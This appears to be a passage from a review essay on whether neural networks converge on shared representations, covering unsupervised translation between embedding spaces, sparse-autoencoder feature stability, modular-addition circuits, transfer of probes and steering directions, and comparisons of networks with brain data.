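mismatch(π) = Σ, over all pairs i < j, of (d_X(i, j) − d_Y(π(i), π(j)))²

This method can fail when the distances are symmetric. If they were 40, 40 and 50, swapping the two towns at the ends of the longest side would leave the mismatch at zero, so it would be impossible to tell from the maps which town was which.

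Noise can make a wrong match look better than the right one. Suppose P and Q are 50 kilometres apart, P and R 40, and Q and R 42, but a second map gives these distances as 50, 42 and 41. The squared differences add up to 2² + 1² = 5 for the correct pairing, but only 1 if P and Q are swapped.

Blind matching therefore works only if the true pairing, or one close to it, fits best. This is a stricter test than calibration by shuffling, which only requires the true pairing to beat 95 per cent of random ones. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible pairings, so a similarity score could pass the shuffling test even if some 180,000 wrong pairings fitted better. A failure in blind matching is less informative than a success, because the program may not have found the best pairing.

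### vec2vec

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to text encoders, networks that turn each passage into a single vector so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Its program, vec2vec, learns to translate one encoder's vectors into another's. It trains on a million vectors from each encoder. The two sets come from similar kinds of text but have no passages in common.

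An adapter, a small network of its own, moves each encoder's vectors into a shared space. A further network T processes them there, and an output adapter turns the result into a vector for the other encoder. If A₁ is the first encoder's input adapter and B₂ the second's output adapter, the translation is

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

Without correct answers to learn from, vec2vec combines four training objectives:

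- **Adversarial loss.** Additional networks learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make them fail. The same contest takes place in the shared space.
- **Reconstruction loss.** A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own encoder's space should come back unchanged.
- **Cycle-consistency loss.** A vector translated into the other encoder's space and back should end where it started, so training penalises ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
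- **Vector space preservation.** The dot product of two vectors should stay the same after translation.

A translator could satisfy the adversarial loss while swapping all passages about football with passages about cooking, as long as its outputs had the same distribution as the target model's embeddings. It could also satisfy the cycle-consistency loss if the return translation reversed the swap. Preserving dot products rules out swaps that change the relations between passages. For one pair of encoders, removing either the cycle-consistency or the preservation loss cut accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

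Accuracy here is the share of passages whose translated vector is closer to the same passage's vector in the target encoder than to any other passage's. Jha and colleagues tested five encoders. Three were built on BERT, an older language model, and two on other models. The table compares vec2vec with leaving the vectors untranslated.

| Test texts | Chance | Both built on BERT: untranslated | Both built on BERT: vec2vec | Different base models: untranslated | Different base models: vec2vec |
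|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 Wikipedia passages | 0.01% | 99–100% | 99–100% | 0% | 82–100% |
| 800 tweets | 0.1% | 89–100% | 91–100% | 0% | 53–100% |
| 8,192 medical records | 0.01% | 59–100% | 46–100% | 0% | 1–60% |

The BERT-based encoders hardly needed a translator, presumably because they still share much of BERT's original coordinate system. On medical records, translating from one of them to another even lowered accuracy from 98 to 60 per cent. The real evidence comes from encoders with different base models. For these, the translator did impressively well on Wikipedia passages, the kind of text it was trained on. It did much worse on medical records, though still far better than chance.

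Results were also weaker for CLIP's text vectors, ranging from 0 to 72 per cent depending on the other model and the direction of translation. Training was unstable, and only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated encoders reached 80 per cent accuracy in the allotted time, compared with 14 of 15 between related ones. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs.

"Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" presents its results as support for a "strong" Platonic hypothesis, which holds that networks with the same objective and modality, but different data and architectures, converge on a universal space, and that translation between them can be learned without paired examples. The claim about translation is strong, but its scope is narrower than that of the original hypothesis, which covers different objectives and modalities. The Umwelt hypothesis also predicts close agreement between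 encoders that handle the same kind of data for the same purpose.

### A rotation is almost enough

The adapters in vec2vec are non-linear and can distort a space, so their success doesn't show that the two spaces had the same shape to begin with. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) replaced them with a linear map that is an average of several rotations.

The method first divides each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters. It matches the cluster centres across the two sets by comparing how similar each centre is to the others in its own set, and repeats this 30 times because single attempts often go wrong. It then describes each passage by its similarity to each matched centre in its set, and pairs it with the average of the 50 passages in the other set that have the most similar descriptions. Finally, it computes the rotation that best fits these pairs, rotates the vectors, finds better pairs and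 computes a new rotation, repeating these steps many times.

Dar's method reached 96 to 100 per cent accuracy on the same five encoders using 60,000 passages, with 8,192 of them reserved for testing. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card. Accuracy occasionally fell to about 90 per cent, but only for one pair of encoders.

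This is better evidence of a common shape, but the match is not exact. The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its target was only 0.49 to 0.71 (a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees). Dar notes that subtracting each encoder's average vector beforehand lowers these figures. Even so, a translated vector can be closer to the right passage than to any other and still not be very close to it.

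### Matching pictures with words

Translating between vision and language models is harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, began with only ten categories, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes. They averaged a vision model's vectors over many photographs of each category and a language model's vectors over several phrases naming it. They then searched for the pairing of picture averages with word averages that best preserved the distances between categories.

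Most of the models beat the chance accuracy of 10 per cent. The best vision model, DINOv2, reached 80 per cent on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 with one language model, and 100 per cent on sharper pictures of the same categories with another. How a vision model was trained mattered more than its size, which gives little support to the idea that scale drives the agreement.

Schnaus and colleagues also tried larger sets, drawn from two collections of 100 categories. Accuracy was often high below about 40 categories and fell as the sets grew. Even the good results are optimistic, because the team used the true pairing to select categories that the two models arranged alike. Some of the failures may come from the search, because the team could prove that it had found the best pairing only for sets of up to 40 categories. Symmetry is another obstacle, because if cats and dogs are at about the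 same distance from each of the other categories, swapping them barely changes how well the pairing fits.

The team also found that alignment fell steadily as they shuffled more of the true pairs, even in networks with random weights. Part of the common structure may therefore come from the pictures and texts themselves rather than from learning.

In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) moved from matching categories to matching individual photographs and captions. Their method, GeoWarP, adapts Dar's approach: it matches 30 clusters in each space, then refines a single distance-preserving map. They fitted it to photographs and to captions of other photographs, using seven vision models and three language models.

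The matching score is the average share of candidates that lie closer to an item than its true partner does, with 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for chance. GeoWarP averaged 0.154, so among 1,000 captions, about 154 wrong ones would be closer to a photograph than the right one. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million picture–caption pairs, scored 0.0006. GeoWarP still classified 47 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

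When the photographs and captions came from separate collections, the average worsened only to 0.236, so the method was doing more than recovering a hidden pairing. The models agreed more consistently on broad clusters than on the neighbourhoods within them. This fits the loss of agreement that Koepke and colleagues found in dense pools of pictures and captions.

Schnaus and colleagues also reran the earlier methods on text encoders. Dar's method scored 0.0003 and GeoWarP 0.0000, while vec2vec averaged 0.41, not far from chance. That average includes failed runs, so it is a better guide than the best run to what someone without pairs could expect. GeoWarP works best where CKA is high, but measuring CKA requires pairs, so a user with none can't tell in advance whether to trust the result.

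### Aligning people's brain data

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied Dar's method to brain scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. For each person, they trained an encoder to produce similar vectors each time that person saw the same photograph. They then looked for rotations between the eight sets of vectors, using only photographs that only one participant had seen.

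The test used 515 other photographs that everyone had seen. A vector translated from one person's data was matched to the right photograph in another person's data 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. Combining the rotations into one space common to all eight people raised accuracy to 82 per cent. Rotations fitted with up to 485 shared photographs reached 88 per cent, so the paired examples added fairly little. Accuracy varied with the people being compared.

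Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that all eight encoders had the same architecture and objective, which may have contributed to the alignment. The result doesn't favour either hypothesis, because people have similar eyes, brains and surroundings. Artificial networks matched the brain data less well. Even with paired photographs for fitting, the best of four networks identified the right photograph only 29 per cent of the time through a distance-preserving map, and 51 per cent through a more flexible linear one.

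### When a working connection misleads

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that two representations can have a low stitching penalty even when they contain different information, so a low penalty doesn't prove that they are alike.

Smith and colleagues trained one network to recognise grey handwritten digits and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They stitched the colour network's lower layers to the digit network's upper layers, training the stitching layer to assign each colour to one of the ten digit classes. The hybrid classified the patches with 100 per cent accuracy, above the digit network's 99 per cent on digits, although the patches contained no shapes. The researchers also succeeded when they replaced the colour network's lower layers with ten clusters of random noise. The stitching layer only had to map ten groups to ten regions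 that the digit network already separated.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the problem arises because stitching can't detect which differences between inputs each network ignores. Theory supports inferring that stitching will work from the similarity of two representations, but not the reverse. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that similar kernels limit the error after stitching.

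Blind translation is less vulnerable to this objection because it uses no labels. The distances between ten random noise clusters are unrelated to those between digits, so a blind match would fail. Matching broad groups also isn't enough to find individual passages. If 8,192 passages fell into ten equal groups, a translator that matched only the groups would find the right passage about once in 819 attempts. But successful translation doesn't show that two networks rely on the same cues. One network could recognise birds by shape and another by plumage, and they might arrange the species alike wherever shape and plumage vary together.

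### Could overlapping training data explain the success?

The text encoders and the brain data share enough fine structure to identify single items, even though the distances between items agree only approximately. Unpaired translation between pictures and captions has so far recovered mainly coarse structure. Both results could arise without a common model of reality if the systems had learned from the same material.

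For text encoders, this is a serious possibility. Jha and colleagues and Dar both trained their translators on different passages for each encoder, but the encoders had already learned from other text. Four of the five encoders are built on BERT or RoBERTa, which were both trained on English Wikipedia, and the test passages also come from English Wikipedia. Neither study measured the overlap. The good results on tweets suggest that the agreement extends beyond Wikipedia, but they don't rule out other shared sources.

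The coarse match between DINOv2 and a language model could come from shared subject matter, because people photograph and write about many of the same things. Shared documents can't explain it, since DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. Schnaus and colleagues mostly used careful descriptions of photographs, and they caution that much web text doesn't describe visible scenes and may have less structure in common with pictures.

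An experiment could separate these explanations by training pairs of encoders from scratch on document collections with a controlled overlap. If translation failed once the encoders had no documents in common, the present results would be little evidence about convergence. If translation worked without shared documents but failed when the collections covered different subjects, shared surroundings would be the better explanation, as the Umwelt hypothesis holds. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that translation would work in both cases, as long as each collection was broad enough to reveal the same underlying world.

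## Whether networks learn the same features and circuits

Even if the representations of two networks could be translated perfectly into each other, the networks might still work differently inside. To find out, researchers look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes and uses, such as "this word is French". Networks usually encode a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. A circuit is a group of connected units that carries out part of the computation, such as adding two numbers.

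Two networks can have the same geometry but different parts, because a rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. If one network stores a berry's colour in one unit and its size in another, each unit in a copy rotated by 45 degrees stores a mix of the two. Networks can also have the same parts but different geometry, as with the two birds that both represented colour and size but weighted them differently.

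### From neurons to dictionaries

Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits. They called this universality, though it is a much weaker claim than the view that all capable systems share their representations. Dravid and colleagues (2023) searched a collection of vision models for units that respond alike, which they named Rosetta neurons. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 language models that differed only in their random starting weights and found that only a small share of neurons recurred across the models.

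Single neurons may be the wrong parts to compare, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, which Bangachev and colleagues used to compare networks, offer an alternative. They re-express a layer's vector h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions, and almost all the weights z are zero for any one input. The list of directions is called a dictionary, and each entry is a candidate feature. An encoder computes the weights from h, and a decoder computes the sum. Many researchers hoped that such a dictionary would list the features a network uses.

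Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order but different starting weights. Each dictionary had 32,768 features. An algorithm paired the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximise the average similarity of their directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, and a dictionary of 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent.

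Across nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one dictionary had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner responded to fragments of words. Overlap fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent, so the percentages depend heavily on the method.

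All these autoencoders were trained on the same network, so the mismatches can't come from differences between networks. Comparisons of dictionaries from two networks therefore need this figure as a baseline. For example, a 40 per cent match between two networks would be low if two dictionaries for one network matched at 90 per cent, but about as high as one could expect if they matched at 42 per cent.

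Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature in one autoencoder's dictionary, counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar direction. The average was about 75 per cent. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

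Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to surface patterns. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of the stable features.

The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders often learned different axes for the same subspace. Some of the differences between dictionaries therefore reflect different axes rather than differences in the network's geometry.

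### One dictionary for several networks

Researchers can match features across separately trained autoencoders or train one dictionary for several networks. A crosscoder takes the second approach, adding the outputs of all the networks' encoders into one shared list of weights. At each training step, a universal sparse autoencoder instead computes the weights with one randomly chosen network's encoder and learns to rebuild every network's vectors from them.

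Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, show that such methods pursue two different goals. Let a and b be two networks' vectors for the same picture, E_A and E_B their encoders, and D_B the second network's decoder. The goals are

translation: D_B(E_A(a)) ≈ b

concept consistency: E_A(a) ≈ E_B(b)

Translation requires the first network's features to rebuild the second network's vector. Concept consistency requires the same features to be active in both networks. If reconstruction is exact and no two lists of weights decode to the same vector, each property implies the other. Real dictionaries don't guarantee these conditions. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) can represent the point (1, 1) as the third direction alone or as the sum of the first two. If one encoder uses the single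 direction and the other uses the sum, translation is perfect but the networks share no active features.

Dhimoila and colleagues trained autoencoders on the vectors that three vision models produced for ImageNet images, and varied what the training rewarded besides reconstruction. The models were a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2, and SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. The researchers' scores combine several tests, including whether a feature found in one model can be used to detect or remove a concept in another.

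| Additional training goal | Translation score | Concept-consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, but matching only overall distributions | 0.14 | 0 |
| Both, with about one picture in 100 paired across models | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Achieving one goal didn't reliably achieve the other, so a good translation between two networks is weak evidence that they have the same features, and matching features don't guarantee a good translation. The method that failed completely without pairs compared only the overall distributions of the vectors or weights. The methods that translated between text encoders without pairs also used the relations between items, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

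The crosscoder scored 0.79 for concept consistency when it used the sum of the encoders, but 0 when it used each encoder alone. Its features looked shared because the common weights contained information from every network. The universal sparse autoencoder, which doesn't sum the encoders, scored 0.73 for translation and 0.44 for concept consistency. Human volunteers were better at matching a feature's typical pictures across models when the scores were high, so the scores measure something people can see.

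The framework assumes a version of the Platonic hypothesis in which all networks recover one concept space, so it can't establish that they have the same concepts. It does show how easily a training method can create the appearance of agreement.

That warning applies to *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which presents one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, a single model selects the active features for all four, so that any of them can later use the dictionary without the others. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate autoencoders did. When each model independently selected 128 features for the same stretch of text, an average of 59 were common to all four.

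Descriptions of features also carried over between models. Descriptions that identified a feature clearly in at least one model had an average clarity score of 0.85 across all four models (0.9 counted as clear). But only 17 per cent of the features had such a description. Ognev and colleagues also scored how strongly each feature was tied to the input and to the output, and these scores correlated at only about 0.5 between models. They conclude that the features have similar meanings but only partly similar functions.

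Training rewarded the models for selecting the same features, so some of this agreement comes from the method. In a more informative later test, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for Qwen3.5-2B, whose architecture differs from that of the original four models. The frozen dictionary explained 97 per cent as much variance as Qwen's own autoencoder. The information needed for the old features was evidently accessible in the new model, but a fitted mapping does not show that the model organises its own computation around them.

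### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can't yet work out the complete algorithm of a large language model, but they can come much closer with a network that does only modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. Nanda and colleagues (2023) reported that a small transformer used trigonometry to solve this task. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) claimed that the same algorithm extends to every group operation, including combining rotations or reorderings. Both results suggested that networks reliably find the same solution.

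Zhong, Liu and colleagues disputed this in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained networks to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions and described two algorithms. A dial with twelve positions is enough to show how each works. Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle, which puts them 30 degrees apart when there are twelve. To add 10 and 3, the network starts with angles of 300 and 90 degrees, or the points (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).

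The Clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The result, (0.87, 0.5), lies at 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points, (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees, half the angle of the right answer. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, either at half the answer's angle or directly opposite, and doubling the angle gives the answer in both cases. The network can double the angle approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For this midpoint, that gives a horizontal coordinate of 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18. The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives a vertical coordinate of 0.09. The point (0.18, 0.09) lies at about 27 degrees, and the nearest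 number is again 1.

Both algorithms then give every possible answer c a score and choose the highest. With a, b and c as angles, the scores are

Clock: cos(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes the Pizza score depend on how far apart the two numbers are. For 6 + 7, which also equals 1, the factor is 0.97, and for 10 + 3 it is 0.26. It is zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

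The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues found in a network depended on its attention, the part of a transformer that weights the tokens by relevance and can in effect multiply two inputs. Networks with ordinary attention appeared to use the Clock algorithm, and networks with constant attention the Pizza algorithm. In one network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. As the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. Other solutions were also common, and only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles.

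Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the same trained networks and reached the opposite conclusion. They grouped all the units that share a circle and studied their joint activity just before the layer's non-linear step. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variance, and the points formed a filled disc. The Pizza algorithm's midpoints produce a disc, whereas the Clock algorithm's points would lie on the rim. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock arrangement is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

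*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds the same procedure in both networks, despite low-level differences. The procedure approximates the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. Each group of units similarly narrows down the answer, and together the groups identify it.

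The rebuttal makes modular addition a much weaker counterexample to universality, but some differences remain. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less dependence, their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. A common disc in an early layer doesn't explain that gap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that when a network receives the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, it forms a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. They count the disc and the doughnut as one family because the disc is a projection of the doughnut. Whether the networks have "the same" circuit therefore depends on how much detail the description includes, and an architectural constraint affects those details, as the Umwelt hypothesis would predict.

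Kumar and colleagues (2025) raise the same issue about networks that produce the same output but organise their internals differently. One network could draw a face by computing half of it and mirroring the result, while another could draw each half separately. Even if the two pictures matched exactly, changing one number in the mirroring network could move both eyes, while the same kind of change in the other network would move only one. Such differences matter little to someone who only uses the output, but a great deal to someone who wants to change it predictably.

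### Can a finding in one model be reused in another?

Training a dictionary and describing its features takes a lot of work, and developers keep releasing new models, so it matters whether the results transfer. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, results from one capable model should increasingly transfer to others, whatever their design. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, they should transfer only as far as the models share data, architecture and objectives, and features specific to what one model was trained to do should transfer badly.

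Besides dictionaries, researchers may want to reuse probes and steering directions. A probe w reads whether a concept is present in a layer's vector h, by computing the dot product w·h. A steering direction δ changes the output when researchers add it to h. Reuse requires linear maps between the two models' spaces, and the two tools need opposite ones. If M(A→B) translates vectors from model A to model B, and M(B→A) translates them back,

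steering direction for B = M(A→B) · δ_A

probe for B = M(B→A)ᵀ · w_A

The steering direction has to change B, so it goes from A to B. The probe reads vectors from B, so the map first has to bring them into A's space. Applying the transposed matrix to the probe combines the mapping and the reading in one step.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred features between smaller and larger models of the same family. A dictionary moved from a small Pythia model to a larger one worked poorly without further training, but using it as a starting point cut the computation needed to train a good dictionary for the larger model by 30 to 50 per cent. Probes transferred well on most tasks. Transferred steering directions meant to make a Gemma 2 model answer in another language worked almost fully for some languages and hardly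 at all for others. They worked better for more common languages.

Features that Chen and colleagues classed as structural, such as one that marks the last comma in a list, transferred more consistently than features tied to meaning, which tended to transfer either well or badly. Even a successful transfer could change what a feature did. One GPT-2 feature that turned down an attention component still did so in the larger model, but also turned up another component there.

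Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering directly across model families. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, and tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in twelve combinations of concept, source model and target model. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts, without using any information about either concept. They steered with the difference between a model's average vectors for texts with and without the concept.

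| | Share of the target model's own result that the transferred direction kept |
|---|---|
| Probe (detection above chance) | 81–91% |
| Steering direction (change in output) | 44–93% |

The probe kept more of its performance than the steering direction did in 11 of the 12 combinations. This comparison somewhat favours probes, because the target models' own probes were nearly perfect and the measure compresses differences near the top. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and still did better in 9 combinations. Most combinations were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. Imperfect maps may account for part of the loss in steering. Within each model, the best direction for reading a concept also differed from the best direction for changing it. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of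 steering with the difference between averages.

They also tested a concept that should be specific to each model, namely whether it can answer a given question. The three models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer. Transferred steering directions kept 30 to 79 per cent of their effect, as expected if such a concept transfers poorly, but transferred probes kept 89 to 96 per cent. The models may encode the difficulty of a question in similar ways even where their knowledge differs.

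A probe from another model is a reasonable starting point for detecting a concept, but a steering direction needs to be tested again in the new model. The experiments are less useful for choosing between the hypotheses, because all the models learned to predict text, much of it probably similar, and both hypotheses predict considerable transfer between such models. Distinguishing the hypotheses would require transfer tests between models with different training objectives, at several levels of capability.

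## What brains and networks share, and where they differ

Comparing networks with brains tests convergence more broadly than comparing networks with one another, because a brain learns differently, runs on limited energy and controls a body. Huh and colleagues mention similarities between networks and brains only briefly, as further support for the Platonic hypothesis. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, networks should resemble human brains to the extent that they share human constraints, and the remaining differences should suit each system.

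### Scoring a match with a noisy brain

Many of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers call the fitted linear mapping from a network's activations to voxel responses an encoding model, and usually score it by the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new items.

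Brain measurements are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The noise ceiling is the best score it could reach. If two equally noisy measurements of the same responses correlate at R,

ceiling = √R

With R = 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8, and a model that scores 0.6 has reached 75 per cent of it.

Researchers can estimate R from repeated scans of one person or from scans of different people, and the choice affects what counts as noise. Suppose one person's visual cortex always responds differently to two makes of car and another's never does. Repeated scans would show that this difference between the two people is stable, but it would count as noise in a ceiling based on agreement between people. A model could therefore reach that ceiling without capturing any of the stable differences between people.

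### Dimensions that recur in networks and people

The best evidence for common structure comes from Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They broke the activity of each layer in several sets of vision networks into independent directions of variation, and gave each direction d two scores:

universality(d) = median, over the other networks, of how well each network predicts d

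brain similarity(d) = mean, over eight people, of how well each person's visual cortex predicts d

Both scores are correlations on held-out items and use 872 photographs that all eight people had seen in a scanner. The table shows how closely the two scores were related. Directions with more variation tend to score higher on both, and the last column adjusts for this.

| Networks compared | Directions | Correlation between the scores | After allowing for variation |
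|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of one design, with different starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 with different training tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In the trained networks, most directions scored near zero on both measures, and a small group scored high on both. This pattern held after adjusting for how consistent the brain data were between people. The untrained networks had the highest correlation, but their shared directions were much less brain-like. In a late layer, those directions mainly reflected simple properties such as broad gradients of brightness. The shared directions of trained networks grouped pictures by content, such as food, animals or sports.

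Almost no directions were both brain-like and confined to a few networks. Such directions would be common if brain-like vision depended on a particular architecture or objective. Their rarity is good evidence that, at least among the networks tested, architecture and objective matter less than many neuroscientists had assumed.

But the networks within each trained set had learned from the same pictures. Chen and Bonner note that universality always depends on which networks are compared. Networks trained only to count red pixels, for instance, would share a direction of little use for anything else. In a preliminary analysis, networks trained on different kinds of natural pictures, including faces and places, still shared some brain-like directions.

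The median also hides partial alignment, which the Umwelt hypothesis predicts. Suppose 8 of the 19 architectures share a direction that the other 11 lack. For each of those 8, the other 7 predict the direction well and the 11 predict it badly, so the median is low and the direction looks idiosyncratic.

Chen and Bonner also reduced each network to its five or ten most universal directions and found that its RSA score with the brain stayed about the same or rose slightly. They conclude that these directions drive the similarity. The result may partly reflect the measure, because RSA compares distances, and directions with little variation barely affect them. *Representation Biases* (2026) argues that networks represent some features more strongly than others, and that a feature's share of the variance isn't always a good guide to its importance.

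*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) reports that Hosseini and colleagues (2024) divided a fixed set of stimuli into those on which networks agreed and those on which they disagreed. Networks and brains also diverged more on the second group. This fits the "Anna Karenina" view that unshared representations are mostly errors. But some stimuli may be harder to represent consistently, in which case people would also agree less with one another about them. A separate noise ceiling for each group could rule this out.

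### Shared structure that doesn't grow with ability

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 models on 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. The study summarised each model's table of similarities by 50 dimensions, matched the dimensions one-to-one across models, and corrected the scores for chance by shuffling the pictures. A dimension that every model shared exactly would score 1. The highest score was 0.54, which is 64 per cent of the 0.84 that repeated analyses of a single model typically reached.

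When volunteers looked at the pictures with the highest weights on each dimension, they found no common theme for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, but a shared object or concept for 80 per cent of the most universal ones. Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects (correlation 0.74).

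The link with human judgements was equally strong, at 0.76. People had seen three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42 per cent of their choices, and the less universal half predicted 37 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent, so the less universal half still contained some information about how people see objects.

These results support the idea that models share common structure, but not that this structure grows with ability. A model's average universality was almost uncorrelated with its size (0.08) and its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). Mahner and colleagues also found no significant effect of architecture among models with the same training. However, some of their comparisons were too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The comparison between purely visual training and training with captions covered only nine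 models.

Narrowly trained networks scored clearly lower. Networks trained on single visual tasks, such as removing noise from a picture or estimating depth, averaged 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the type of task, while the median for all models was 0.22. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of similar networks trained on varied objects. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts these low scores, but Huh and colleagues also exempt narrow systems from convergence. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours models built for tasks people find useful.

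### Different models, similar brain scores

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 224 vision models predicted human brain activity. Models with very different architectures and objectives did almost equally well when other factors were held constant. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect on their accuracy.

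The near-equal scores may mean that the models had learned similar representations, or that the scoring method missed differences between them. Conwell and colleagues raise the second possibility because the models' representations clearly differed. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) describes a similar case, in which networks with the same architecture but different training objectives and data organised their middle layers very differently but could still get similar brain scores.

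Two studies from 2021 show how much the measured match between networks and brains depends on the method. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, tested nine networks on 62 pictures and found that all of them predicted brain responses well after training and fitting to the brain data. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks*, used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare 14 networks with people. The networks fully captured responses to real objects in early visual areas but not in later ones, and they failed to capture responses to artificial objects in either.

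Averages over the whole visual cortex can also hide differences, because two models with the same average match could match different parts of it. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that Sartzetaki and colleagues (2024) found that video models matched early visual regions best, while training on the meaning of a scene mattered most for matching later ones.

Newer work suggests that scale brings networks closer to the brain only up to a point. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf compared over 600 models with eight sets of brain recordings in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. Alignment rose with computing power and training data, then levelled off. Architectures differed greatly in alignment when models had little training, but these differences shrank as training grew. For architecture, though not necessarily for other constraints, this result favours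 the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that constraints matter less as models become more capable.

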